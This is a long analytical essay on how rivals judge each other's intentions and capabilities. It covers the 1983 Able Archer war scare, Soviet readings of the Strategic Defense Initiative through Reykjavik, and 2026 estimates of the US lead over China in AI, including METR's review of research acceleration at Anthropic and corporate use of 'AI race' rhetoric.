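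Reagan was more willing to believe that the Soviets were afraid. A week after Able Archer, he wrote in his diary that they were so paranoid about being attacked that someone should tell them "no one here has any intention of doing anything like that". He later wrote that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat", and that he would like to explore this face to face (National Security Archive, 2013). In *Article Review 1024*, a review of Miles's work, Torigian (2021) points out that this belief helped lead Reagan towards a more stable relationship with Moscow. If he overestimated Soviet fear, the mistake probably made war less likely.

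The 1990 board harshly criticised the 1984 estimates. It thought analysts should have set out several explanations for Soviet behaviour, giving the probability of each and the danger of wrongly rejecting it. Even analysts who thought the fear was probably not real could then have seen a case for precautions, as in the first section's worked example. These could have taken little effort, such as checking how the next exercise would look from Moscow.

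The board did not entirely follow its own advice. It treated the unusual Soviet actions as a single pattern, although it accepted that some had harmless explanations. It had "little doubt" that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, but said the depth of their worry was hard to judge.

### How close was it?

Writers who think war was narrowly avoided rely mainly on the board's report, Perroots's letter and Gordievsky's testimony. When the report came out, the National Security Archive (2015) said it showed that the war scare "was real". Kaplan (2021) went further in *Apocalypse Averted*, using newly released State Department documents to argue that the superpowers came closer to nuclear war than historians had known.

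Miles replies, as Mark Kramer, Gordon Barrass and several other historians did before him, that Western documents show what Western officials believed about Moscow. Gordievsky smuggled out KGB orders that prove RYaN existed, but none of them mentions a link to Able Archer. His evidence for that link was his memory of an urgent telegram sent on 8 or 9 November. Nobody has found the telegram, and KGB officers who were in Washington do not remember it. Their not remembering it is weak evidence, because the board describes a telegram to stations in Western Europe. The board also had a report that another Warsaw Pact intelligence officer was busy that month collecting information on a major NATO exercise, but such work is routine and does not show that anyone expected an attack.

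Politburo records are stronger evidence for Miles. The Politburo held an emergency meeting after the Korean airliner was shot down, but none over Able Archer. At its first meeting after the exercise, on 15 November, it discussed only domestic matters. On 24 November it decided that Soviet forces should not shoot down the next foreign aircraft to stray across the border, which would be an odd decision for leaders who had just feared a nuclear attack. A few men could have met at Andropov's sickbed instead, but his bodyguards remembered no emergency visits.

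Miles also argues from the timing of the Soviet alert, which he says ended on 9 November, just as the script reached nuclear use, when leaders who feared a disguised attack would have been most afraid. This argument is less convincing, because the board found only that the alert was over by 11 November, and Miles elsewhere describes the whole period from 7 to 11 November as involving nuclear use.

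Later interviews with both Soviet and American officials may be unreliable. Sergei Akhromeev, a senior Soviet general in 1983, said in 1991 that the general staff had not considered war imminent, yet the board had a report that he called it "imminent" in 1984. McFarlane told the board he could not remember hearing anything about Able Archer, but Miles cites an interview with him from about the same time as evidence that the White House deliberately kept Reagan and other leaders out of the exercise.

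An incident six weeks before the exercise may better show whether Soviet commanders expected an attack. On 26 September a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, and the general staff accepted his judgement at once. Miles argues that commanders who expected an attack would have challenged him. Torigian agrees that the incident may reveal more than Able Archer does, though its details are still disputed. He also warns against taking too much comfort from a calm response to the exercise, because Soviet officers saw a similar one every year and knew much of the script.

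On the evidence now available, Soviet leaders were seriously afraid of falling behind the United States, and some of their air units prepared for possible war. There is little sign that the leaders expected an attack that week, and none that they decided to strike first. Documents that could change this conclusion are still unavailable. The KGB's archives have never been generally open, and a British intelligence assessment was still secret when Miles wrote. Censors removed much of the American report's passage on what Soviet forces did during the exercise. According to the National Security Archive, the State Department has also deleted war scare records that it had already declassified and published.

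## The Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983 to 1987

On 23 March 1983, less than eight months before Able Archer, Ronald Reagan announced on television that the United States would look for a way to stop ballistic missiles in flight. He hoped to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" (*The Star Wars Speech*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2004). The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon became known as Star Wars. Its most ambitious proposed weapons were lasers and particle beams, some of them to be placed in orbit, and nobody knew whether they would work.

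The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty barred both superpowers from defending their whole territory against missiles, on the theory that neither would attack if it could not escape retaliation. Soviet leaders now had to judge whether the Americans could build such a defence, and what they might do once they had one.

### What the shield was for

American officials disagreed about the purpose of SDI. Reagan wanted to protect people, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted mainly to strengthen deterrence, according to their requirements for the first phase, which the State Department has published. The chiefs assumed that a Soviet first strike in 1996 would use about 8,500 warheads, with about 4,700 in the first wave. They required the first phase to disrupt Soviet war plans, but asked for near-perfect protection only against small attacks.

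A senior Pentagon official told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that even a limited shield over American missiles could deter an attack, because the Soviets could not be sure of destroying them. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, wanted a wider defence. "I am not interested in a point defense," he said, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting*. The national security adviser, Frank Carlucci, asked about the argument that deploying a defence in phases could cause instability. Weinberger answered that the first phase would not be destabilising if it could hit missiles while their engines were still burning.

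Soviet planners had reason to find Weinberger's preferred version, a shield that stops missiles soon after launch, more alarming than a shield over missile silos. A shield over silos protects a country's ability to retaliate but leaves its cities exposed. One that stops missiles soon after launch can also protect the cities from retaliation.

### The X-ray laser at Livermore

Edward Teller, who had championed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, was now promoting a laser powered by a nuclear explosion. The device would send out beams of X-rays in the instant before the blast destroyed it. Scientists were developing it at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California. Roy Woodruff, who directed the work, believed that a discussion between Teller and Reagan had been "a major factor" in the decision to pursue SDI, according to a 1987 memo quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1988).

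Woodruff also believed Teller was misleading the government. The fullest public account of their dispute is *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a review by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. In December 1983 Teller wrote to Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, that three measurements from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions. He thought the laser was ready for engineering. Woodruff drafted a letter saying that the agreement was only "qualitative", that many questions about the physics remained and that the laser was not ready for engineering. The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that he not send it. Batzel thought Keyworth, a physicist, would know how to read a letter from a "technical optimist" like Teller.

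A year later Teller made a much bigger claim to Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser. He wrote that a single laser "the size of an executive desk" might shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. This design, Super-Excalibur, was mainly theoretical and had not undergone a nuclear test. Woodruff drafted another correction, in which he called building such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely". He wrote that at current funding the laboratory would not reach even the brightness planned for an earlier, weaker design by the end of the century, though it might do so sooner with about $150 million a year. Batzel objected to the request for money and again preferred that Woodruff not send the letter.

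Woodruff instead briefed Nitze in person for about two hours, and he had also met Keyworth. But he never gave his views to Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, who had received a similar letter from Teller. He also never reached William Casey, the CIA director, whom Teller's colleague Lowell Wood briefed in April 1985. Some of Wood's claims rested on test results that the laboratory later found were wrong. Woodruff resigned as head of the weapons work that October.

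GAO found that the laboratory's official statements, including some of Woodruff's own, resembled most of the statements he objected to. In January 1984 he had told Keyworth and others that two of the three disputed measurements were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. The laboratory scientists GAO interviewed disagreed about how accurate Teller and Wood had been.

The GAO review showed that others shared Teller's optimism. It compared his statements with the laboratory's official ones but did not judge whether either set was true. GAO also did not search the official records for anything like the executive-desk claim. Batzel had told Congress in 1986 that no data supported that claim, though he later added that none refuted it. The officials who heard from Teller and Wood said they had not felt misled, but this is only modest reassurance because McFarlane and Casey were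 not well equipped to check the physics.

The dispute over the X-ray laser was secret until 1987, when an anti-SDI group released details. After the General Accounting Office issued its report, Energy Secretary John Herrington warned weapons scientists not to disagree in public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*. Soviet analysts following American claims about the laser would therefore have heard the optimists more easily than the doubters who knew the test results.

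### What physicists could say in 1987

The American Physical Society (APS), the main professional body for American physicists, asked a panel led by Nicolaas Bloembergen and Kumar Patel to examine the beam weapons. The panel included scientists from weapons laboratories and the Air Force. In April 1987 it concluded in its *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology* that there was not enough information to decide whether the weapons could work. The panel said that even in the best circumstances, an informed decision would require a decade or more of intensive research.

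The panel estimated how much each type of weapon had to improve. The most developed chemical lasers had produced more than 200 kilowatts and needed to be at least 100 times as powerful. The pulses from excimer lasers, which use short-lived molecules in a gas, needed about 10,000 times as much energy. Scientists had demonstrated an X-ray laser, but nobody had proved that it could be militarily useful. The panel also warned that improving missiles, adding decoys or attacking the defences might be easier for the Soviet Union than building the defences would be for the United States.

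The panel did not assess costs, strategic stability or interceptor rockets, so it had not shown that every kind of missile defence was out of reach. Gregory Canavan, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, disputed its conclusions about beam weapons in a debate with the panel's chairmen, published as *Debate on APS Directed‐Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987). But James Abrahamson, the head of SDI, was not counting on lasers soon either. He told Reagan after the October 1986 summit that a first defence could be in place by 1993, with lasers only in the second or third generation, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Presidential Briefing*.

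### How a shield can look like a sword

A partial shield is more useful to the side that attacks first. Suppose the Soviet Union has 8,000 long-range warheads and the United States has a shield that can destroy 1,400. The shield would do little against the Soviet first wave the Joint Chiefs expected. But if the United States struck first and destroyed seven-eighths of the Soviet warheads, the Soviet Union would have only 1,000 left to retaliate with, and the shield could in principle stop them all.

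| Who strikes first | Soviet warheads launched | Arriving without a shield | Arriving with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 4,700 | 4,700 | 3,300 |
| United States | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

These numbers are invented, except for the size of the first wave, and they overstate how well the shield would work. If the shield missed one warhead in ten, 100 would still arrive, which should be enough to deter any president. Decoys would weaken it further. With nine convincing decoys for each surviving warhead, the shield would face 10,000 objects. If it destroyed 1,400 of them at random, about 860 warheads would get through. But a Soviet worst-case planner could not assume that the decoys would work, especially against a defence that hit missiles before they could release decoys.

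American analysts reasoned in the same way about Soviet defences. *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (Podvig, 2017) quotes an American intelligence estimate that the Soviets would value their missile defences for weakening "a degraded U.S. retaliatory attack". Soviet leaders reached the same conclusion about Reagan's plan as soon as he announced it. They also considered it together with more accurate American missiles and the coming Pershing IIs.

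*The strategic offense initiative?* (Westwick, 2008) argues that historians have overlooked a second Soviet fear, that a laser able to destroy a missile might also attack the ground. Soviet officials often called SDI "space-strike weapons" for this reason. In 1985 two American defence analysts, Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, calculated that lasers powerful enough for missile defence could set cities on fire within minutes, so the idea was not just propaganda. Nitze told the secretary of state, George Shultz, that the Soviet concern was "not entirely misplaced".

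American physicists who advised the State Department in 1986 agreed that such weapons were feasible but considered them much less effective than nuclear ones. They therefore thought the United States could credibly deny any offensive purpose. Mikhail Gorbachev had already rejected this kind of assurance in June 1985, three months after becoming Soviet leader, when he wrote to Reagan that a weapon is judged "by its capabilities, but not by public statements regarding its mission". Reagan replied that such matters could not be taken on faith, and then assured him that the United States did not intend to use SDI to gain an advantage.

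### Four Soviet readings

The Soviet response was less unified than it looked from Washington. Podvig reconstructed that response from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on the arms industry.

Soviet scientists doubted that the weapons would work soon. A commission that the Soviet government set up shortly after Reagan's speech, led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, concluded that even prototype beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Soviet engineers had already worked for years on a missile-defence laser before abandoning it in 1978. Velikhov's judgement was close to the American panel's in 1987, so scientists on the two sides agreed more with each other than with the enthusiasts in their own countries.

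The scientists still feared what a working system could do, despite doubts about its feasibility. A study group led by the space scientist Roald Sagdeev and the defence analyst Andrei Kokoshin warned in 1984 that beam weapons in space could blind an enemy's command centres in a first strike.

The Soviet weapons industry saw an opportunity, and in July 1985 it won approval for two large research programmes, one for defences on the ground and one for weapons in space. They were meant to prepare the technology by 1995, without any commitment to deploy it. Many of the projects were older than SDI. The space programme also included nearly every Soviet satellite and launcher then under development, and the Mir space station, probably to make their funding more secure. An American analyst who saw only the list of projects could have mistaken this budget tactic for an enormous new effort to match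 SDI.

Some Soviet officers were more frightened. Geli Batenin of the general staff said in 1986 that an attack from space "could come in nanoseconds". But the military also doubted that Soviet industry could build a good shield. The military set unrealistically demanding technical requirements for one, and in 1987 it judged that a new defence system for Moscow was not ready for service.

Gorbachev had to choose between these views. He worried about the arms race and its cost, but in 1985 the leaders who shared his doubts had no worked-out alternative to the industry's plan. In March 1986 he asked his advisers, "Maybe we shouldn't be so afraid of SDI?"

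The industry's plan also risked sending a misleading signal. One of its projects was Skif-DM, an 80-tonne test craft for an anti-satellite laser, and in 1985 the government ordered an early launch. By 1987 Gorbachev was trying to ban weapons in space, so officials cancelled the experiments that looked most like weapons tests. The Politburo approved the flight only at the last moment. On 15 May 1987 a guidance error sent the craft into the Pacific, which probably spared Gorbachev from having to justify the flight.

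### One word at Reykjavik

Gorbachev and Reagan met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. Gorbachev brought plans for deep cuts leading to the abolition of nuclear weapons, which the Americans had not expected. A White House briefing paper, published in *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006), predicted that he would be "coy" and that Reagan would have to "smoke" him out. On the night between the two days of talks, American negotiators were still working from proposals that Reagan's conversation with Gorbachev had made out of date.

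According to the American record in the State Department's *Cold War* (1986), the two sides had agreed on most of a deal by the last session. Both would halve their strategic weapons within five years and stay in the ABM Treaty for ten. The American draft would then abolish all ballistic missiles by the end of 1996, while the Soviet draft would abolish all strategic weapons, including bombers. When Gorbachev pressed Reagan on the difference, Reagan said he would be happy to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said they could do that, and Shultz said, "Let's do it."

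The talks then failed over testing. The Soviet draft banned tests of missile defences in space and confined research and testing to laboratories. The American draft allowed anything consistent with the ABM Treaty, but the two governments disagreed about what the treaty permitted. Reagan said researchers would eventually have to test their laboratory work outdoors, and that he had promised Americans he would not give up SDI. He asked Gorbachev not to turn down the agreement over one word. Gorbachev replied that if he let the Americans develop a space defence while both sides disarmed, people in Moscow would call him a fool.

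Reagan could not see why anyone would fear a defence against weapons that would already have been abolished. He wanted it as insurance against a future "madman", and he offered to share the technology. Gorbachev did not believe the offer, arguing that the United States would not even share milking machines.

Deep cuts would have made a missile shield more effective, which explains some of Gorbachev's worry. A shield that could destroy 1,400 warheads might stop an entire force of 1,000, even if no first strike had reduced it. Neither draft allowed the United States to deploy defences during the ten years, but years of testing in space would have left it better prepared to deploy them quickly if the agreement broke down. Reagan, in turn, thought the Soviets might build new missiles after the ten years, and he wanted a defence ready if they did.

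*National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan's later directive on arms control, described the Soviet package as focused on "killing" SDI. Gorbachev had said in the negotiations that he was not trying to bury SDI and that the United States could continue it after ten years. The documents Podvig examined fit Gorbachev's account better. They suggest that Soviet officials saw SDI as an obstacle to remove before cutting missiles, and Podvig found no sign that they ever considered trading missiles for limits on it.

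On 30 October the Politburo discussed a new position that would allow tests in the air and at test sites on the ground, but not in space. This came too late to save the bargain, which might have failed in Washington even without the dispute over laboratories. The Joint Chiefs warned there that eliminating ballistic missiles would require large increases in spending on conventional forces.

### Why Gorbachev dropped the condition

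On 26 February 1987 the Politburo agreed to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles without waiting for an agreement on SDI. People often credit this decision to Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile. At a Moscow forum that month, with Gorbachev present, Sakharov criticised both SDI and the Soviet insistence on linking it to missile cuts.

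The papers from that week suggest that Gorbachev dropped the link for political reasons. The day before the decision, his adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him the strongest known argument for dropping it (National Security Archive, 2019). Yakovlev hardly discussed SDI. He argued that a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had weakened Reagan, that Reagan had less than two years left in office, and that only a major Soviet initiative could produce an agreement in time. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear tests, and a bold offer would limit the damage to its image in Europe. Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, repeated these arguments to the Politburo.

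Growing confidence that the Soviet Union could defeat a shield probably contributed to the February decision. Two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo had asked for plans to counter such a shield. Engineers proposed missiles that would burn out sooner, missile bodies that rotated so that a laser could not heat one spot, better decoys, and ways to attack American satellites. Soviet officials estimated that the main anti-satellite programme would cost less than 1% as much as the space programme of 1985. Leaders did not approve these plans until the summer of 1987, after the February decision, but a memo that January had already described many of the measures.

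The resulting treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. It removed the Pershing IIs, which gave Soviet officers their own reason to support it.

Gorbachev was still worried about SDI. Westwick points out that Moscow kept linking SDI to cuts in long-range missiles until 1989. When Reagan told him at the December summit that the United States meant to deploy a defence, Gorbachev answered, "I think you're wasting money."

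### Did SDI end the Cold War?

Some American writers argue that SDI forced Gorbachev to make concessions because the Soviet Union could not afford a technological race. Weinberger similarly said at the time that SDI might be the only thing keeping the Soviets at the negotiating table.

Podvig's evidence contradicts most of this argument. When the Soviet Union agreed in late 1984 to return to arms talks, its negotiating positions had barely changed since 1983, and its planners had not yet taken SDI into account. The 1985 programmes contained little new spending, and most of the projects never got beyond paper research. Soviet officials did not seriously discuss moving money from weapons to civilian needs until about 1988, after they had made the main decisions about SDI. Podvig concludes that SDI hindered disarmament, partly by strengthening the Soviet officials who wanted to continue the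 arms race.

His evidence is limited because it comes largely from one official's papers and Soviet military spending figures are unreliable. The papers also cannot show how far a general fear of falling behind in technology made Gorbachev want to end the competition. SDI may have added to that fear without appearing in any budget. However, Gorbachev got his first big missile treaty by setting aside the dispute over SDI while the United States was still pursuing the programme. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that SDI forced him to act.

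SDI also failed to discourage the Soviet Union from investing in missiles. In February 1987, the same month the Politburo dropped its condition, the government approved work on a warhead that would glide through the atmosphere to evade an American shield. Soviet engineers flew it twice in 1990. Russia tested it again in 2004, this time in response to new American missile defences.

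## How far ahead is the United States in AI?

Most people who estimate the gap between American and Chinese AI think the United States is ahead. In 2026, their estimates of its lead ranged from about three to nine months. The people making these estimates often compared different things, and many had a stake in the answer.

Two of the estimates came from the heads of national security policy at Anthropic and OpenAI, who appeared that summer on a podcast from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic said American *frontier models*, the most capable at a given time, were six to nine months ahead. He thought the lead would be about 18 months without *distillation*, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another. Sasha Baker of OpenAI guessed about six months. Chan (2026),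 a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, had told a congressional committee in April that Chinese models lagged by several months or more.

Two other estimates cover only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The research group Epoch AI (2026) measured these models' cybersecurity skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used general benchmark scores and found that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public. President Trump gave no number when he insisted that "We are leading China, and all others" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

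| Date (2026) | Source | What they compared | American lead | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Chan | Leading models on many benchmarks | Several months or more | Wants policy to rely less on chip controls |
| Summer | Chhabra, Anthropic | Frontier models | 6–9 months | Sells competing models; wants chip controls |
| Summer | Baker, OpenAI | Frontier models | About 6 months | Sells competing models |
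| September | Trump | Not stated | "Leading" | Political credit |
| October | Epoch AI | Open-weight models, on cybersecurity | 6–7 months | Sells no frontier model |
| December | Raschka | Best open-weight model against best closed model on sale | About 3 months | Sells no frontier model |

Differing interests explain little of the variation between these estimates. Anthropic benefits if officials see its lead as valuable but fragile, and it gave the highest estimate, but Epoch AI's figure for cybersecurity falls within the same range. Chhabra's estimate of 18 months is much harder to check, because nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have built without distillation. Chan accepts that distillation helped them but says it cannot fully explain their progress, because they have also published real innovations of their own.

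### Why the estimates can all be right

Suppose the best American model gains one point a month on some test, and American companies use each new model internally for four months before selling it. Today their best model on sale scores 103 and their best unreleased model scores 107. If a Chinese company releases a model that scores 100, one analyst could correctly report that it is three months behind the best American model on sale, and another that it is seven months behind the best unreleased one.

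This may explain part of the difference between Raschka's and Chhabra's estimates, though Chhabra did not say whether he was counting unreleased models. Raschka also made his estimate several months later, after a new Chinese release.

A lead measured in months can also hide a change in the ability gap. If American models start to gain two points a month and the Chinese company stays seven months behind, the gap doubles from 7 points to 14, but someone counting months would report no change.

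For some purposes, the size of the US lead matters less than what Chinese models can do. Chhabra pointed out that even if the gap stays the same, Chinese models will eventually become capable enough to be dangerous. If one of them can break into a hospital's computers, it does the hospital little good that American models are six months ahead.

Who is ahead depends on the measure. Chris McGuire argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that total computing power, which depends on the number and quality of a country's chips, matters most in AI hardware. American companies have a large spending advantage. According to Chan, Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. But Chhabra said China was adding seven to eight times as much energy as the United States, so electricity is less likely to hold China back.

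China may lead in the spread of open-weight models. Chan reported that Chinese models had passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that Airbnb's customer service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. American companies still earned far more from their models.

Military use is the hardest to compare. Chan says that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for both attack and defence, but he does not estimate their progress. The US Department of Defense's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Budgets do not measure what soldiers can do with the technology, and slow adoption could cancel a lead in models. A nine-month American lead would be lost, for example, if American forces took 24 months to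 put a new model into service and Chinese forces took 12. American forces would then be using 24-month-old models, while Chinese forces would be using the equivalent of American models from 21 months earlier.

Baker said that OpenAI and the US government were discussing how to evaluate models from around the world, so that they would share an understanding of "what we're even talking about". Common tests would narrow some of these disagreements, but they would not reveal unreleased models to outsiders.

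### Progress inside the laboratories

In 2026, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, an unusually close look at its unreleased work. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined internal data on training, computing power and the performance of unreleased models. It also interviewed about 15 employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI helping with the research. Full *recursive self-improvement*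 would mean AI building its successors without people, but METR said Anthropic's researchers still mostly used AI as an assistant.

The evidence has several weaknesses. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Employees said in informal polls that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because one person's productivity differs from a whole company's pace.

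Readers outside Anthropic cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He argued in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Japan had a similar reason to hide its strength from Russia before 1904.

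Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford says the acceleration is visible only when unreleased models are counted. Mowshowitz largely agrees, and thinks someone looking only at public models could see a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. But Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7, and adding the newest models raised it only to 1.9, so those models account for a modest part of the acceleration.

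Anthropic may also have been slow to recognise its own position. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-driven research.

### Google's more cautious figures

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that it had seen no significant overall acceleration in its AI research, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The company surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote more than 75% of its production code, but people still had to correct about 88% of the changes. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, solved only about half the tasks in an internal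 test.

Google also measured progress with an index built from 92 tests. After 1 April 2026 the index rose by 0.118 points a month, about 30% faster than the earlier rate of 0.091. The difference was not statistically significant, so it could easily be chance. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more investment and computing power.

OpenAI's results were also mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, but it still describes humans as central to the work. A second iXBT article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that OpenAI measured overall progress with an internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. By that measure, progress had averaged 16.4 points a year since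 August 2025. Epoch's own estimate, for the period since late 2024, was 14 points a year.

| Company | Who measured | Recent rate of progress divided by comparison rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, using internal data | About 1.9 |
| Google DeepMind | The company | About 1.3, possibly by chance |
| OpenAI | The company | About 1.2, compared with Epoch AI's estimate |

These results conflict less than they appear to, because METR thought the true figure for Anthropic could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and Google's estimate is at the bottom of that range. The companies used different tests and comparison periods, so the table cannot show which is speeding up most. Google did not find a significant difference, but its research may still have accelerated.

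Google's leaders sounded more confident in public. The week Argon came out, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was starting on a path of recursive self-improvement. At the end of November, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that such improvement was driving the recent leap in its models, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. The evidence may have changed in six weeks, but a technical report on safety also calls for more caution than an interview about competing with OpenAI and Anthropic. A foreign analyst would have to decide which better described the company's position.

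Public models do not settle how far ahead the United States is either. In a November 2026 METR study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

A Chinese planner preparing for the worst could assume that Anthropic's progress had tripled in speed, while a colleague could reasonably assume it had sped up by 30%. Americans face the same problem with unreleased Chinese models. If Chinese companies also keep their best work private, a comparison that counts unreleased American models but not Chinese ones will exaggerate the American lead.

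### Is China racing to AGI?

Even a perfect measure of the gap would not show what China wants. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, and described the effort as "racing". But the United States could want AGI first whether or not China was pursuing it, so the recommendation alone is weak evidence of China's aims.

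The idea of such a race had developed in Washington over several years. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, officials worried in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI in general, and then increasingly about China. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, three more ideas spread among policymakers: AGI would come soon, it would arrive suddenly, and the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage. Anyone who accepts all three will find even a small chance of a Chinese AGI programme alarming.

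Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers have a different goal, which is to use AI to improve manufacturing, health care, science and public services. He cited the 2017 national AI plan, the more recent "AI Plus" initiative and heavy support for robots. Rendall and colleagues similarly conclude that China does not yet appear "bent on racing to superintelligence" (AI that far exceeds human abilities). They warn that an American race could provoke China into racing too.

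People who suspect that China is making a serious AGI effort also have evidence. Chan himself notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI. Chhabra says that China's Politburo has devoted a session to AI, and that Xi Jinping has made clear how important he considers the technology strategically. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in a 2024 essay that the Chinese Communist Party would "wake up" to AGI. Chinese leaders' present focus on adoption does not refute this, because he was predicting what they would do later.

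China's drive to make its own advanced chips is more ambiguous. Chan calls it "Manhattan Project-like", the same comparison the commission used for AGI, but he says American restrictions accelerated it. A government that only wanted better factories and hospitals would also need its own chips if foreign suppliers might cut it off. The programme is good evidence that China wants to be self-sufficient and weaker evidence that it wants AGI. It would still give China more of the computing power it would need if its leaders later decided to pursue AGI.

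Chan attributes China's focus on adoption partly to government priorities and partly to a shortage of computing power and capital. If the shortage eased, Chinese companies might put more money into larger models without any change in their long-term aims. Americans watching them would have trouble telling whether the spending reflected a new policy or an old ambition that the companies now had the means to pursue.

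A Chinese decision to stop releasing open-weight models would be just as hard to interpret. Americans might take it as a sign that China had begun a secret race. But Chhabra suggests the Communist Party may restrict releases because it fears losing control over powerful models inside China, which could help people hack infrastructure or get around internet censorship.

On present evidence, Chan's interpretation fits official Chinese policy better than the idea of a government-led race. Some Chinese companies probably want to build AGI, and the state is helping to create the conditions for it. American companies announced AGI as their goal without a government order, so the absence of a national AGI programme in China would be only partly reassuring.

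### How companies used the race

American technology companies have helped to popularise the idea of a race, and many have benefited from it. *When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, April 2026) traces how the idea has been used. An article in Transformer by one of the four covers much of the same history.

China's 2017 plan aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The next year Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate about a scandal over users' data and warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition could let Chinese competitors get ahead. Defence contractors made a related argument for more military spending. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. After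 Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang told the president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America had to win "the AI War".

Others cited the race to argue for government restrictions. A federal commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called in 2021 for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first, and called for stricter chip controls. Aschenbrenner urged a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power supplies. Soon after his essay appeared, he started a fund to invest in energy, chips and data centres. The fund reportedly grew to more than $1.5 billion.

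People have cited China to argue for both less regulation and more, depending on what they wanted from the government. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said it was an open secret in Washington that attaching China's name to a proposal would get it done. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the idea of an arms race as a critical asset for American AI companies because it wins them government patronage.

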